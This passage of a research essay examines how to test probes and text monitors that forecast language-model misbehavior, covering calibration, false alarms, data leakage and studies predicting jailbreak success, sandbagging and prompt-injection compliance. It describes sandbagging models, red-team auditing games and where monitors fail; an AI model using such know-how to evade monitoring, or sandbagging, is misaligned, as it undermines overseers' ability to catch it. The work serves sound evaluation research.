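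They did recalibrate stated confidence in a second experiment, on competition math problems. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state its confidence accurately, isotonic regression reduced the ECE of its stated confidence to 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe was still better at ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative.

A gain in ranking is harder to dismiss, because Platt scaling can't improve ranking. On GLM-4.5-Air, the probe's AUROC was still 0.11 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.15) after the researchers removed cases in which the model's reasoning had already given a probability. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the gain in a similar check was 0.055, which could have been due to chance. These experiments also concern wrong answers, not misbehavior.

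### When the base rate changes

A forecast can be perfectly calibrated in a test and far off in ordinary use. Suppose a company calibrates the combined forecast on the 1,000 transcripts, 10% of which contain misbehavior, and then applies it to traffic in which only 1% do. If π is the old base rate and π′ is the new one, the correction multiplies the odds of each forecast by the ratio of the base-rate odds:

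new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

Here the ratio is (1/99)/(1/9) = 1/11. A forecast of 0.55 has odds of 11 to 9, and multiplying by the ratio gives odds of 1 to 9, or a probability of 0.10. A forecast of 0.05 becomes 0.005. In Platt scaling, this correction changes only m, which falls by ln 11 ≈ 2.4.

To estimate the new base rate, the company can adapt the earlier correction for a judge's labeling errors. In the test, 55% of the transcripts with misbehavior and 5% of those without received the combined forecast's higher value. If 5.5% of all transcripts now receive it, the base rate is (0.055 − 0.05)/(0.55 − 0.05) = 1%. This estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 4.5% instead of 5%, the estimate would be about 2%.

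Both calculations assume that only the mix has changed, and that honest transcripts and those with misbehavior each look the same as they did in the test. If so, the false-alarm rate at a given threshold would stay the same, because it depends only on the honest transcripts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found that this rate often changes. They tested detectors that use a model's internals to flag jailbreak prompts, and set each threshold to give 5% false alarms on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, a linear probe's false-alarm rate at the same thresholds was 12% to 20%, depending on the language model. Chance variation in a sample of 200 could plausibly explain a rate of only up to about 9%.

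The odds correction can't fix this, because the harmless prompts are different. Setting the threshold on prompts like those in use does fix it, but the probe then catches fewer attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues set it this way, the average detection rate over 12 families of attack fell from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. The earlier rates were higher partly because the probe was flagging far more harmless prompts than intended.

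### Deciding what to review

Suppose a review costs C and prevents a loss L if the transcript contains misbehavior, which has probability p. Without a review, the expected loss is pL, so the company should review when pL exceeds C, that is, when p exceeds C/L. If reviewers catch three quarters of the misbehavior in the transcripts they review, the threshold rises to C/(0.75L).

The table shows the total cost for the 1,000 transcripts, in units of L, for three values of C/L. It includes the earlier screening monitor, which assigns a score of 0 to 500 transcripts without misbehavior and 0.20 to the other 500, which include every transcript with misbehavior.

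| Policy | C/L = 0.04 | C/L = 0.2 | C/L = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Review everything | 40 | 200 | 400 |
| Text monitor | 40 | 80 | 100 |
| Combined forecast | 40 | 65 | 85 |
| Combined, overconfident | 49 | 65 | 85 |
| Screening monitor | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Perfect knowledge | 4 | 20 | 40 |

At C/L = 0.2, for example, a user of the text monitor reviews the 200 transcripts with a forecast of 0.30 and misses 40 cases of misbehavior in the rest. In units of L, the reviews add 40 and the missed cases add another 40, for a total of 80. With the combined forecast, the user reviews 100 transcripts and misses 45 cases, for a total of 20 + 45 = 65.

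Relative value is the share of the possible saving that a forecast achieves:

V = (E_ref − E)/(E_ref − E_perfect)

Relative value is (E_ref − E)/(E_ref − E_perfect), where E is the cost of acting on the forecast, E_perfect is the cost with perfect knowledge, and E_ref is the cost of reviewing everything or nothing, whichever is cheaper. WMO describes it as a skill score for expense. At C/L = 0.2, the text monitor's relative value is (100 − 80)/(100 − 20) = 0.25 and the combined forecast's is 0.44.

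How much the probe adds depends on the user's C/L. At 0.04, it adds nothing, because even a forecast of 0.05 justifies a review, so the company should read every transcript whether it uses the text monitor or the combined one. At 0.4, the text monitor has no value because none of its forecasts reaches the threshold, while the combined monitor has a value of 0.25. The screening monitor has no value at 0.2 or 0.4, but at 0.04 it has the highest value of the monitors, 0.56.

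Overconfidence does no harm at C/L = 0.2 or 0.4, because the overconfident forecasts of 0.95 and 0.01 fall on the same sides of the threshold as the calibrated forecasts of 0.55 and 0.05. At C/L = 0.04, the forecast of 0.01 falls below the threshold, so the company skips 900 transcripts that it should have read. The total cost is 49, compared with 40 for reading everything. Miscalibration only matters when it moves a forecast across a user's threshold, but a developer who supplies a monitor to many users won't know all their thresholds.

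Failing to correct for a new base rate can be just as expensive. If only 1% of transcripts contain misbehavior and C/L is 0.2, reviewing nothing costs 10L per 1,000 transcripts. A company that still uses the old forecast of 0.55 will review 55 of them and find 5.5 cases on average. The reviews cost 11L and the missed cases 4.5L, for a total of 15.5L. With the corrected forecast of 0.10, which is below the threshold of 0.2, the company would have reviewed none. Silva Filho and colleagues describe an equivalent remedy, which is to keep the old forecasts and raise the threshold, here from 0.2 to 0.73.

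### How many alarms are real

Many researchers choose a threshold by its false-alarm rate, but even at a rate of 1%, most alarms can be false if misbehavior is rare. Suppose a monitor with that rate flags 95% of the transcripts that contain misbehavior, and one transcript in 1,000 does. Out of 100,000 transcripts, 100 contain misbehavior and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, or 999. So 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or 8.7%, are real.

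Catching more misbehavior would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. At the same false-alarm rate, even a monitor that caught every case would be right in only 9.1% of its alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. With 8.7% of alarms real, reviewing every alarm is worthwhile only if a review costs less than 8.7% of the loss prevented by catching a real case, so at C/L = 0.2 this monitor's alarms aren't worth reviewing.

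Few detectors catch 95% of their targets at such a strict setting. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on real users' prompts to give 1% false alarms, and none of the internal detectors they tested caught more than 41.6% of attacks, averaged over the 12 attack families. AUROC was a poor predictor of which detector would catch the most attacks. On Llama-3, the detector with the highest AUROC (0.962) caught 17%, while a linear probe with an AUROC of 0.938 caught 42%. These rates cover all attack prompts, whether or not the attack would have worked.

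The false-alarm rate should also be calculated per unit that the company reviews. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if an agent's task has ten independent checks and any alarm triggers a review, a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% per task. Correlated checks would usually give a lower rate, but a test that scores each check separately can't show how much lower.

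Setting a strict threshold also requires a lot of data. The strictest threshold that clean cases can support is the highest score among them. To be 95% sure that its false-alarm rate is at most α, a researcher needs m independent clean cases, where (1 − α)^m ≤ 0.05. That is 59 cases for a 5% rate, 299 for 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. In one of Gao's experiments, which used web-browsing agents, a probe had an AUROC of 0.87 but only 23 clean cases for calibration. This was too few even for a 10% rate, so Gao's procedure set no threshold.

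In another experiment, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B read tool results containing planted instructions, and monitors had to predict, before the agent's next action, whether it would follow them. The agent attempted each case ten times. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once. It also raised no false alarms, so a lower threshold might have caught some of those cases. A second probe, with a threshold meant to give 10% false alarms, raised them in 18.7% of the cases that included a safe attempt.

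Gao also compared text monitors with monitors that used both text and activations, and the gain from adding activations varied widely. With thresholds meant for 5% false alarms, adding activations raised detection of high-stakes prompts from 38% to 64%, but the text monitor in that experiment used only simple features of the wording. A stronger text monitor, with forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, detected 62% of upcoming refusals on requests that were new to the monitors, and adding activations raised this to 71%. Of the three experiments, only the planted-instruction experiment tested prediction of misbehavior. It also used forecasts from a Qwen model of that size. At the 5% setting, the text monitor detected two of the 38 cases, and the monitor that also used activations detected one. At the 10% setting, both detected the same 22.

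## Designing a test that does not overstate skill

A forecaster can earn a good skill score without being able to tell which cases will go wrong. Meteorologists noticed this when some of their forecasts scored better than they expected from experience. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, traced the inflated scores to tests that pooled places with different climates. Tests of interpretability tools can overstate skill in the same way and in several others. These flaws usually raise a probe's score more than an untrained text reader's, because the probe learns from labeled cases.

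### Pooling cases with different base rates

Hamill and Juras imagine a planet with two small islands where forecasters can know only how often each island has a warm day. Suppose 84% of days are warm on one island and 16% on the other. A forecaster who repeats those two numbers every day has an average squared error of 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.134. If the scorer pools the islands, the base rate is 50%, a constant forecast of 50% has an error of 0.25, and the forecaster's skill relative to that forecast is 0.46. This score rises as the difference between the two climates grows, even though the forecaster still knows nothing about a particular day beyond the island's base rate. In simulations of the two islands, AUROC and Gilbert's score also rose.

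Real forecasts show the effect too. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of U.S. forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day. Pooling every location gave a Gilbert score of about 0.415. When they grouped locations by how often they get that much rain, scored each group and averaged the results, they got about 0.28. Part of the gap arises because the forecasts were better in wet places, which carry most of the weight in the pooled score.

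For a language model, the islands are families of prompts. Suppose 500 test prompts ask for harmful instructions as thriller dialogue and half of them succeed, while another 500 ask bluntly and 2% succeed. A forecaster that recognizes only the family, and says 0.50 or 0.02 accordingly, scores as follows:

| Test cases | Error of the base rate | Error of the forecaster | Skill | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
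| All 1,000 prompts | 0.192 | 0.135 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Thriller prompts only | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Blunt prompts only | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.50 |

The pooled AUROC is high because nearly all the successful prompts are thrillers (250 of 260) and most of the unsuccessful ones are blunt (490 of 740).

Researchers can avoid this by scoring each family separately against its own base rate. For AUROC, this means comparing successes only with failures from the same family. A single skill score for all families depends on how their results are combined. Suppose a probe can distinguish the families and also removes 20% of the squared error among thriller prompts, but none among blunt ones. Its pooled skill is 0.43. Summing the probe's errors over both families and comparing the total with the summed errors of the two family base rates gives a skill of 0.19. Averaging the two families' skill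 scores gives 0.10.

The summed version is higher than the average because thriller prompts, whose outcomes are much less certain, account for 93% of the error that could be removed. If the 20% gain had been among blunt prompts instead, the summed version would be 0.01 and the average would still be 0.10. The summed version suits a company whose traffic has this mix of prompts, while the average suits a researcher who wants to know how the probe does in a typical family. The average is noisier, though, because half of it depends on a family with only ten successes.

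Hamill and Juras warn that a base rate computed from the test cases themselves is too strong a reference, because it is calculated from the same outcomes being forecast. The problem is worse in small families. In a family of 20 prompts, a forecaster who knew the true rate would have about 5% more squared error than this reference, on average. A base rate from other data in the same family, if there are any, is a fairer reference.

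Anyone who reads a prompt can see whether it is a thriller, so telling thriller prompts from blunt ones should not count as skill here, even if it is a real ability. Responding to a similar objection, Hamill and Juras accept that the pooled score is correct relative to a pooled climate, but argue that it misleads people because the difference between the climates should be used as a predictor.

Pooling prompt families can also inflate incremental skill. A probe trained on labeled prompts learns that half of the thriller prompts succeed. An untrained text monitor may give those prompts higher probabilities, but it has no labels from which to estimate their exact success rate. Recalibrating the text monitor within each family removes this advantage.

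Hamill and Juras also recommend scoring the base-rate forecast itself to check that the result is zero. In this example, that means running the forecaster that outputs 0.50 or 0.02 through the scoring code before any probe.

### Shortcuts

Scoring within families doesn't help if something else in the test correlates with the label. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained probes on deceptive and honest text, then tested whether they could detect sandbagging, which is deliberately performing below one's ability, for example on a test of dangerous skills. When the test mixed text from different models, the probes caught 89% of the sandbagging. When the deceptive and honest text came from the same model, they caught 2%, with a 95% interval of 0% to 8%. The probes had learned to tell which model wrote the text, and could even separate one model's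 honest answers from another's.

Those probes used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize a passage, rather than the suspected model's activations. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found a similar weakness in probes on activations. Fomin combined 18 prompt datasets, most of them containing only malicious or only harmless prompts. A classifier identified a prompt's dataset 89% of the time from Llama-3.1-8B's activations and 97% of the time from sparse autoencoder features, compared with about 6% for guessing. Since a prompt's dataset usually determines its label, a probe can score highly by recognizing the dataset while learning little about attacks.

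Fomin removed 14 sparse autoencoder features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets. This did not solve the problem, because other features compensated and AUROC fell by only 0.1 points. Changing the test is safer. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing texts from the same model, running the detector on two sets of honest text, and controlling for whether the answer is correct. Controlling for correctness matters for text monitors too. In their experiments, a monitor's suspicion scores correlated with wrong answers (absolute correlation 0.66), which can result from honest ignorance as well as sandbagging.

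A probe can also rely on evidence in the visible text. If a system prompt tells a model to sandbag, the instruction affects the activations, but anyone can also read it in the transcript. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Filtering out text that revealed the behavior, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Filtering may not remove all of this evidence, because activations at later tokens carry information from earlier ones.

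A cleaner control is to build cases whose text doesn't reveal the label. In their tests with misleading hints, Hollinsworth and colleagues discarded every question where the response mentioned the "answer key". In another test, on political censorship by a Qwen model, they had an automated judge score each answer for deceptiveness from 0 to 100 and kept only answers above 90 or below 10. Dropping the middle scores makes the labels more trustworthy but removes the borderline cases, so the probe's AUROC would probably be lower in ordinary use.

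Where the text can't be cleaned up, a researcher can run the same monitor with and without the probe's scores. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier work that measures a probe's value this way and calls the gain the "black-to-white boost". This gain, expressed as a skill score, is the probe's incremental skill.

### Leaks from the test set

Suppose a researcher runs each prompt 30 times and randomly assigns 20 of the runs to the training set and 10 to the test set. Half the prompts cause misbehavior 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A probe that only stores how often each prompt caused misbehavior in training will have a squared error of 0.09 + 0.09/20 = 0.0945, compared with 0.25 for always predicting the base rate. Its skill on the test set is 0.62, but it would have no skill on new prompts.

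Paraphrases, translations and copies of one answer cut off at different sentences can also leak between the training and test sets, so every version of a prompt belongs in the same set. Other duplicates turn up only in a search. Fomin compared embeddings and found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless. One sign of leakage is that a simple lookup, which copies the label of the most similar training case, does almost as well as the probe.

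Information also leaks when researchers use test results to choose a method's settings. A probe can read any of dozens of layers at any token, and its accuracy depends on which ones they choose. When Fomin moved the Llama probe from the last token of the user's message to the last token of the whole prompt, accuracy rose from 43% to 65% on one dataset and fell from 71% to 29% on another. Fomin's main results for Llama use the final layer by default, although another layer did slightly better. For the other models, Fomin chose the layer with the best accuracy on the held-out datasets, so no unused data remained to test that choice.

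Picking the best-scoring of many tools can produce a large apparent gain from luck alone. Suppose 40 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.70 and are tested on 1,000 cases, 50 of which are misbehavior. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.04. If the probes' errors are unrelated, the best of the 40 will score about 0.79 on average. This overestimate is smaller for probes on neighboring layers, because they make similar mistakes, but it stays large for tools that work in different ways.

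Researchers often try many detector variants before choosing one. A team in a 2026 lie-detection contest tried hundreds on more than 30 datasets, according to EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*. Such a search is fine if the researchers choose the detector and its alarm threshold on development data, test them once on fresh cases and report how many of each they tried.

The baseline should be tuned as thoroughly as the probe. Fomin used Llama-3.1-8B as a text judge to spot malicious instructions hidden in emails and other documents. It caught 11% of them with a plain prompt, at a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, and 46% with three examples in the prompt, at a rate of 3.5%. The probe caught 68% at a rate of 3.4%. Its lead was 22 percentage points over the prompt with examples, but would have looked like 57 points if the plain prompt had been the only baseline. Raghav lists a similar imbalance as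 a limitation, since the probe for predicting leaks was trained but the main text monitor's prompt was not tuned.

### Choosing what to hold out

Holding out whole groups of cases protects against many of these problems at once. For the Llama probe, Fomin reports three results:

| Held out of training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random prompts | 0.996 |
| One whole dataset at a time | 0.912 |
| One whole category at a time, such as all jailbreaks | 0.884 |

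Individual results varied widely around the averages. When a dataset of malicious instructions planted in tool results was left out of training, the probe for Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in it, and the probe for the small model Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Both had an AUROC above 0.99 on random prompts. For two collections of openly harmful requests, accuracy was 71% when Fomin held out one at a time and 45% when both were held out, presumably because training on one helped the probe classify the other. These results show how much the choice of data split can change a score, but they don't measure how well anyone can forecast misbehavior, because the probes label prompts rather than answers.

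A split by prompt family tests whether a probe trained on one family, such as thriller dialogue, still works on another, such as requests written in code. A split by scenario holds out whole settings, such as every episode set in a bank. Splitting by scenario matters most for agents, because episodes built from one template share files, tools and characters. Raghav used six scenarios, all from a single template, so a probe that passed on a held-out scenario might still fail on a different kind of task.

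A split by time trains the probe on data from before a certain date and tests it on later data. This is the closest to real use, since users invent new prompts and developers update their models. It also guards against some leaks that nobody thought to look for.

The headline result should come from the hardest of these splits, with results from the easier ones reported beside it. If a company can already list and label a kind of misbehavior, it can train a text classifier to catch it, so a probe is most valuable on cases nobody anticipated. Performance can be much worse on those cases. Anthropic fine-tuned open models to judge whether they had lied, and the models reached an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar types of lie but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones.

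A split can be too hard to be informative. For example, few people would reject a jailbreak probe because it fails to detect flattery. Fomin also notes that held-out datasets may be easier or harder than real traffic and don't test a probe against attackers who adapt to it.

### Two tests on unfamiliar inputs

Hard splits can also reveal skill that would not show up on easy ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 tiny models to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The first requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the second also requires proper nesting. The training data contained no strings on which the rules disagree, such as ")(". The researchers tried to predict which rule each model would apply to those strings, using only its activity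 on familiar ones.

They looked at attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier token counts at a given point. Some heads singled out the positions where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones, which is what someone checking for proper nesting would look for. The baseline predictor used only each model's training settings, namely its depth, its width and the strength of a penalty on large weights. Li and colleagues report these AUROCs:

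| Predictor | Random models held out | One combination of depth and penalty held out |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of a nesting-style head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The internals look unnecessary on the random split because the settings act like prompt families. Models with one layer never learned the nesting rule and models with two layers mostly leaned toward it, so depth alone gives a good base rate. The 30 models in each held-out combination share the same depth and penalty. They differ only in random seed and in width, which had no significant effect, so predictions from the settings were very unlikely to score above 0.5. The internals still separated these models, which shows that they hold information about individual models that the base rates don't. The estimate is rough, because only six of the nine combinations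 included models of both kinds.

Some of the heads that predicted the rule worked against it. When Li and colleagues made attention weight every earlier token equally, models with one kind of nesting-style head got worse at rejecting badly nested strings, while models with another kind got better. A feature can therefore predict a behavior well without causing it.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that causal features were the most dependable predictors of whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer unfamiliar inputs correctly. They used five tasks, including one that asks whether an item's price falls between two limits. The researchers located the part of the model's activations that encodes an intermediate step, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. To predict whether the answer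 to a new prompt was correct, they copied that part of its activations into the model's runs on other prompts that it had answered correctly. If the outputs changed as the copied value implied, the new answer was more likely to be correct.

When Huang and colleagues changed the currency in the price task from dollars to another one, an ordinary probe's AUROC fell from 0.955 to 0.627, while the copying method's fell from 0.907 to 0.856. A researcher who tested only on familiar prompts would have chosen the probe, which did worse after the change. The copying method did best on eight of ten such changes, which included typos, new languages and rephrased prompts. Huang and colleagues had chosen each method's settings on familiar prompts, so the unfamiliar ones remained a fair test.

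The only baselines were probes and the model's own answer probabilities. A stronger language model could have read the prompt and checked whether the price lies between the two limits, so the experiment doesn't show that activations predict errors better than the text does. The researchers also reported only AUROC, on test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, although Llama got 91% of the changed-currency prompts right. The method also requires some idea of how the model solves the task, which is hard to get for deception.

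The findings about causal features are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared different models, and a side effect of learning a rule can be used to identify the models that learned it. Huang and colleagues compared a single model's answers, so it makes more sense to check whether the model's usual mechanism is still working.

### Measuring the uncertainty of a gain

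WMO advises putting error bounds on verification scores, especially for rare events and for comparisons between forecasts. The place to start is the difference between the two forecasters' squared errors on each case:

dᵢ = (tᵢ − xᵢ)² − (cᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here tᵢ is the text monitor's forecast, cᵢ is the combined forecast and xᵢ is the outcome. In the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts, these differences average 0.0125, with a standard deviation of 0.089. The standard error is 0.089/√1,000 = 0.0028, which gives the 95% interval of 0.007 to 0.018. If a researcher treated the two Brier scores as results from separate tests, the interval would run from −0.005 to 0.030, because most of the variation in each score comes from cases that are hard for both forecasters. Using the differences narrows the interval here about as much as collecting ten times as many transcripts would.

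The narrow interval assumes that the transcripts are independent. Suppose they come from 20 families of 50, and the differences within a family have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average then grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the interval widens to −0.001 to 0.026 and the gain might be zero.

In practice nobody knows the correlation in advance. A bootstrap by family takes it into account automatically:

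1. Draw 20 families at random from the 20, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Compute the gain, or the incremental skill, on all the transcripts in the families drawn.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The rest span the 95% interval.

With few families, this interval is unreliable and often too narrow. Intervals that ignore families can be far worse. Fomin's AUROC of 0.912 has a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915, based on 105,034 individual prompts. But the probe's accuracy on single held-out datasets ranged from 43% to almost 100%, so the interval doesn't indicate how well the probe would do on a new dataset.

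A rough calculation shows how many cases a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ with a 95% interval, the number of transcripts should be about

n = 7.9 × (s/δ)² × [1 + (m − 1)r],

where s is the standard deviation of the differences, m is the number of transcripts per family and r is their correlation within a family. For a gain of 0.0125, this comes to about 400 independent transcripts, but about 2,400 if they come in families of 50. With families of ten, about 760 would be enough. Adding families is therefore better than adding prompts to the families already there. A pilot study can supply s and r, but its transcripts shouldn't be part of the final test.

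The last precaution is to register the forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. A researcher who already has the transcripts can keep adjusting the analysis until a gain appears, without meaning to cheat. Before the test, the researcher should write down the event being predicted, the data split, the baselines, the layer, the rules for excluding cases, the sample size and the result that would count as a failure. The researcher should then save a dated probability for every prompt before anyone runs the model and labels its answers. For forecasts made partway through an answer, the researcher can save the probability at that point and then let the model continue.

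A test is stricter still if different people build the models and make the predictions. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team trained some models to underperform, and a second team had to identify them. Probes did well compared with black-box methods, but the red team instilled behaviors that caused false positives in the probes. Researchers who test a probe only on models they trained themselves are unlikely to find such weaknesses.

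## Predicting unsafe answers and jailbreak success

Fomin's probes detect whether a prompt is an attack, but they don't predict whether the attack will work on the model that receives it. The difference matters because most attacks fail. In a red-teaming contest described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), the success rates of seven attack families ranged from 9.4% to 17.2%. A detector that recognized every attempt and predicted that each would succeed would have been wrong more than four times out of five.

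Internals might help more with predicting whether a jailbreak succeeds. A request for bomb-making instructions as thriller dialogue is the same text whether it goes to Gemma or Qwen, so a reader who knows nothing about the two models has to make the same forecast for both. The activations at the end of the prompt differ between the models, and each model computes the start of its answer from them. However, a text forecaster trained on a model's past answers can also learn how that model tends to respond, so internals won't necessarily give better predictions.

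The better method for recognizing attacks depends on the kind of prompt. Fomin compared a probe with LlamaGuard, a text classifier trained on openly harmful requests. At similar false-alarm rates, LlamaGuard caught 97% of such requests and the probe caught 65%, while on jailbreaks LlamaGuard caught 29% and the probe caught 60%.

### Forecasts from the prompt

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, gave the resulting prompts to five small open models and had an automated judge label the answers. The probes used only the activations at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. On data with equal numbers of successes and failures, their accuracy was above 80% for three of the models and at least 70% for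 the other two.

Those results are for attack methods the probes had seen in training. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left one at a time out of the training data. Average accuracy on the left-out method was typically below 70%, and often worse than guessing. The probes did consistently better only on Ministral-8B, which had no safety fine-tuning.

The study doesn't compare the probes with a text forecaster or with a baseline that uses only each attack method's success rate. The success-rate baseline could be strong. Suppose one method succeeds 60% of the time and an equally common one 5%. In a sample balanced to have equal numbers of successes and failures, predicting success for the first method and failure for the second would be right 81% of the time. A probe that had learned these success rates would also do badly on new methods, as the study's probes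 did.

Some evidence suggests that the probes learned more than this. When the researchers pushed a model's activations in the direction that a nonlinear probe associated with jailbreak success, the model complied more often with harmful requests from a separate set that used no attack method.

Balancing the data also makes the forecasts look more useful than they would be in practice. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median jailbreak method succeeded 4% of the time. At that rate, a probe that correctly classified 80% of successes and 80% of failures would raise six false alarms for every success it correctly predicted.

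Another baseline is to ask the model whether it will refuse a request. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) did this with four models, then sent each the same request in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own behavior correctly 95.7% of the time, with an expected calibration error of 0.017. Llama 3.1 405B was correct 80% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.216, because it predicted far too many refusals. On requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, accuracy was between 56% and 79%. Gondil didn't test jailbreaks, which may be harder for a model to predict.

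Gondil also concludes that models are rarely ambivalent, because almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But each request came in only three wordings. With one answer to each, the only possible rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, so the lack of rates near 50% is weak evidence for that conclusion.

### Forecasts during reasoning

Chan and colleagues used a probe to predict from a model's partial reasoning whether its answer would be safe, and also compared the probe with text monitors. They tested open reasoning models whose refusals had been weakened by extra training on mathematics and science. These models often complied with plain harmful requests, so the study is about unsafe answers rather than jailbreaks. The text monitors included GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano, harmful-text classifiers, and ModernBERT, a small language model fine-tuned for the task.

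The table shows results on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, when the monitors had the complete reasoning. The F1 score combines the share of "safe" forecasts that were right with the share of safe answers that the monitor found. The precision-recall area summarizes the trade-off between these two shares over all thresholds, and random guessing would score roughly the share of answers that are safe. All figures are percentages.

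| Model | Guessing | F1, probe | F1, best text monitor | Area, probe | Area, best text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 27.0 | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-14B | 14.0 | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 44.8 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 22.7 | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 25.9 | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

Chan and colleagues conclude that the probe significantly outperforms every text monitor. The F1 scores support this, but by area under the curve the probe is clearly ahead on s1.1-7B and s1.1-32B, about level on two other models, and behind on R1-Llama-8B. F1 depends on the threshold, and the harmful-text classifiers used thresholds meant for flagging harmful text rather than forecasting the answer that follows. Some of the probe's lead in F1 may therefore come from better thresholds.

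Comparing the probe with ModernBERT is the fairest test of whether activations add information, because both learned from labeled examples. ModernBERT's area under the curve was only 47.9 on s1.1-7B. The paper reports the same scores and margins of error for it on R1-Llama-8B, so one set is probably a copying mistake.

The researchers also recruited seven graduate students, who did worse than the probe on 60 test cases. Those who had studied 100 labeled examples did worse than those who hadn't. Interviews suggested that they had relied on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

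The probe performed better when given more reasoning. For forecasts 50 sentences ahead on s1.1-7B, F1 was 35 to 40 after at most five sentences of reasoning, and 50 to 60 after 30 to 40 sentences. Probes trained only on complete reasoning did even better at these early forecasts, which suggests that the model's answer is often settled well before its reasoning ends. Nobody tested a forecast that combined the probe with a text monitor, so it is unknown how much adding the probe would improve on the monitor alone.

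In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how often a behavior would follow, instead of whether it would. To measure these rates, they restarted four open reasoning models ten times after each sentence. For compliance with harmful requests and two other behaviors in free-form answers, the forecasts were typically off by 0.1 to 0.2. Some of that error is noise in the labels. At a true rate of 0.5, for example, the rate observed in ten runs will be off by 0.12 on average. The probes easily beat a constant forecast of the average rate, which is a weak baseline.

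They also found that recognizing a behavior is different from predicting it. Probes trained only on finished answers were much worse at predicting the behavior while the model was still reasoning.

How much activations add also depends on how informative the written reasoning is, which developers can change. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that revealed more about the answer that followed, without showing the models any monitor's verdicts. This helped both text monitors and activation probes predict unsafe behavior better.

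### Calibrated probabilities

No published study appears to use activations to estimate calibrated probabilities of jailbreak success and test them against a strong text forecaster. The closest is *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a system that mainly uses output probabilities. The researchers stopped three open models after the first few tokens of an answer, continued each answer 16 times and had a trained judge label the results. They then trained a language model to predict the share of unsafe continuations from the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step.

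On one set of harmful requests, ProbGuard's forecasts after Qwen3-8B had generated ten tokens had a mean squared error of 0.0141 against the observed shares, compared with 0.1151 for the best existing monitor. The comparison favors ProbGuard because it was trained to predict these shares, while the existing monitors were built for other tasks. One linear probe had an error of 0.55, whereas always forecasting 50% would give an error of at most 0.25.

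A second experiment is more informative, because Huang and colleagues kept the training target the same and changed only the input. These are the squared errors on the same set of requests:

| Input | Qwen3-8B | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the answer so far | 0.0159 | 0.0286 | 0.0055 |
| Output probabilities | 0.0141 | 0.0227 | 0.0043 |
| Activations | 0.0886 | not applicable | not applicable |

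Using output probabilities removed 11% to 22% of the text version's error, while using activations did far worse than text. This is evidence against a large gain from activations, but it covers only one model and one way of using activations. On Qwen3-8B, the gain from output probabilities is probably somewhat larger than the measured 11%, because some of the error is sampling noise in the observed shares, which no forecaster could remove. Judging by the researchers' comparison of 16 continuations with 128, this noise makes up about a third of ProbGuard's error on that model.

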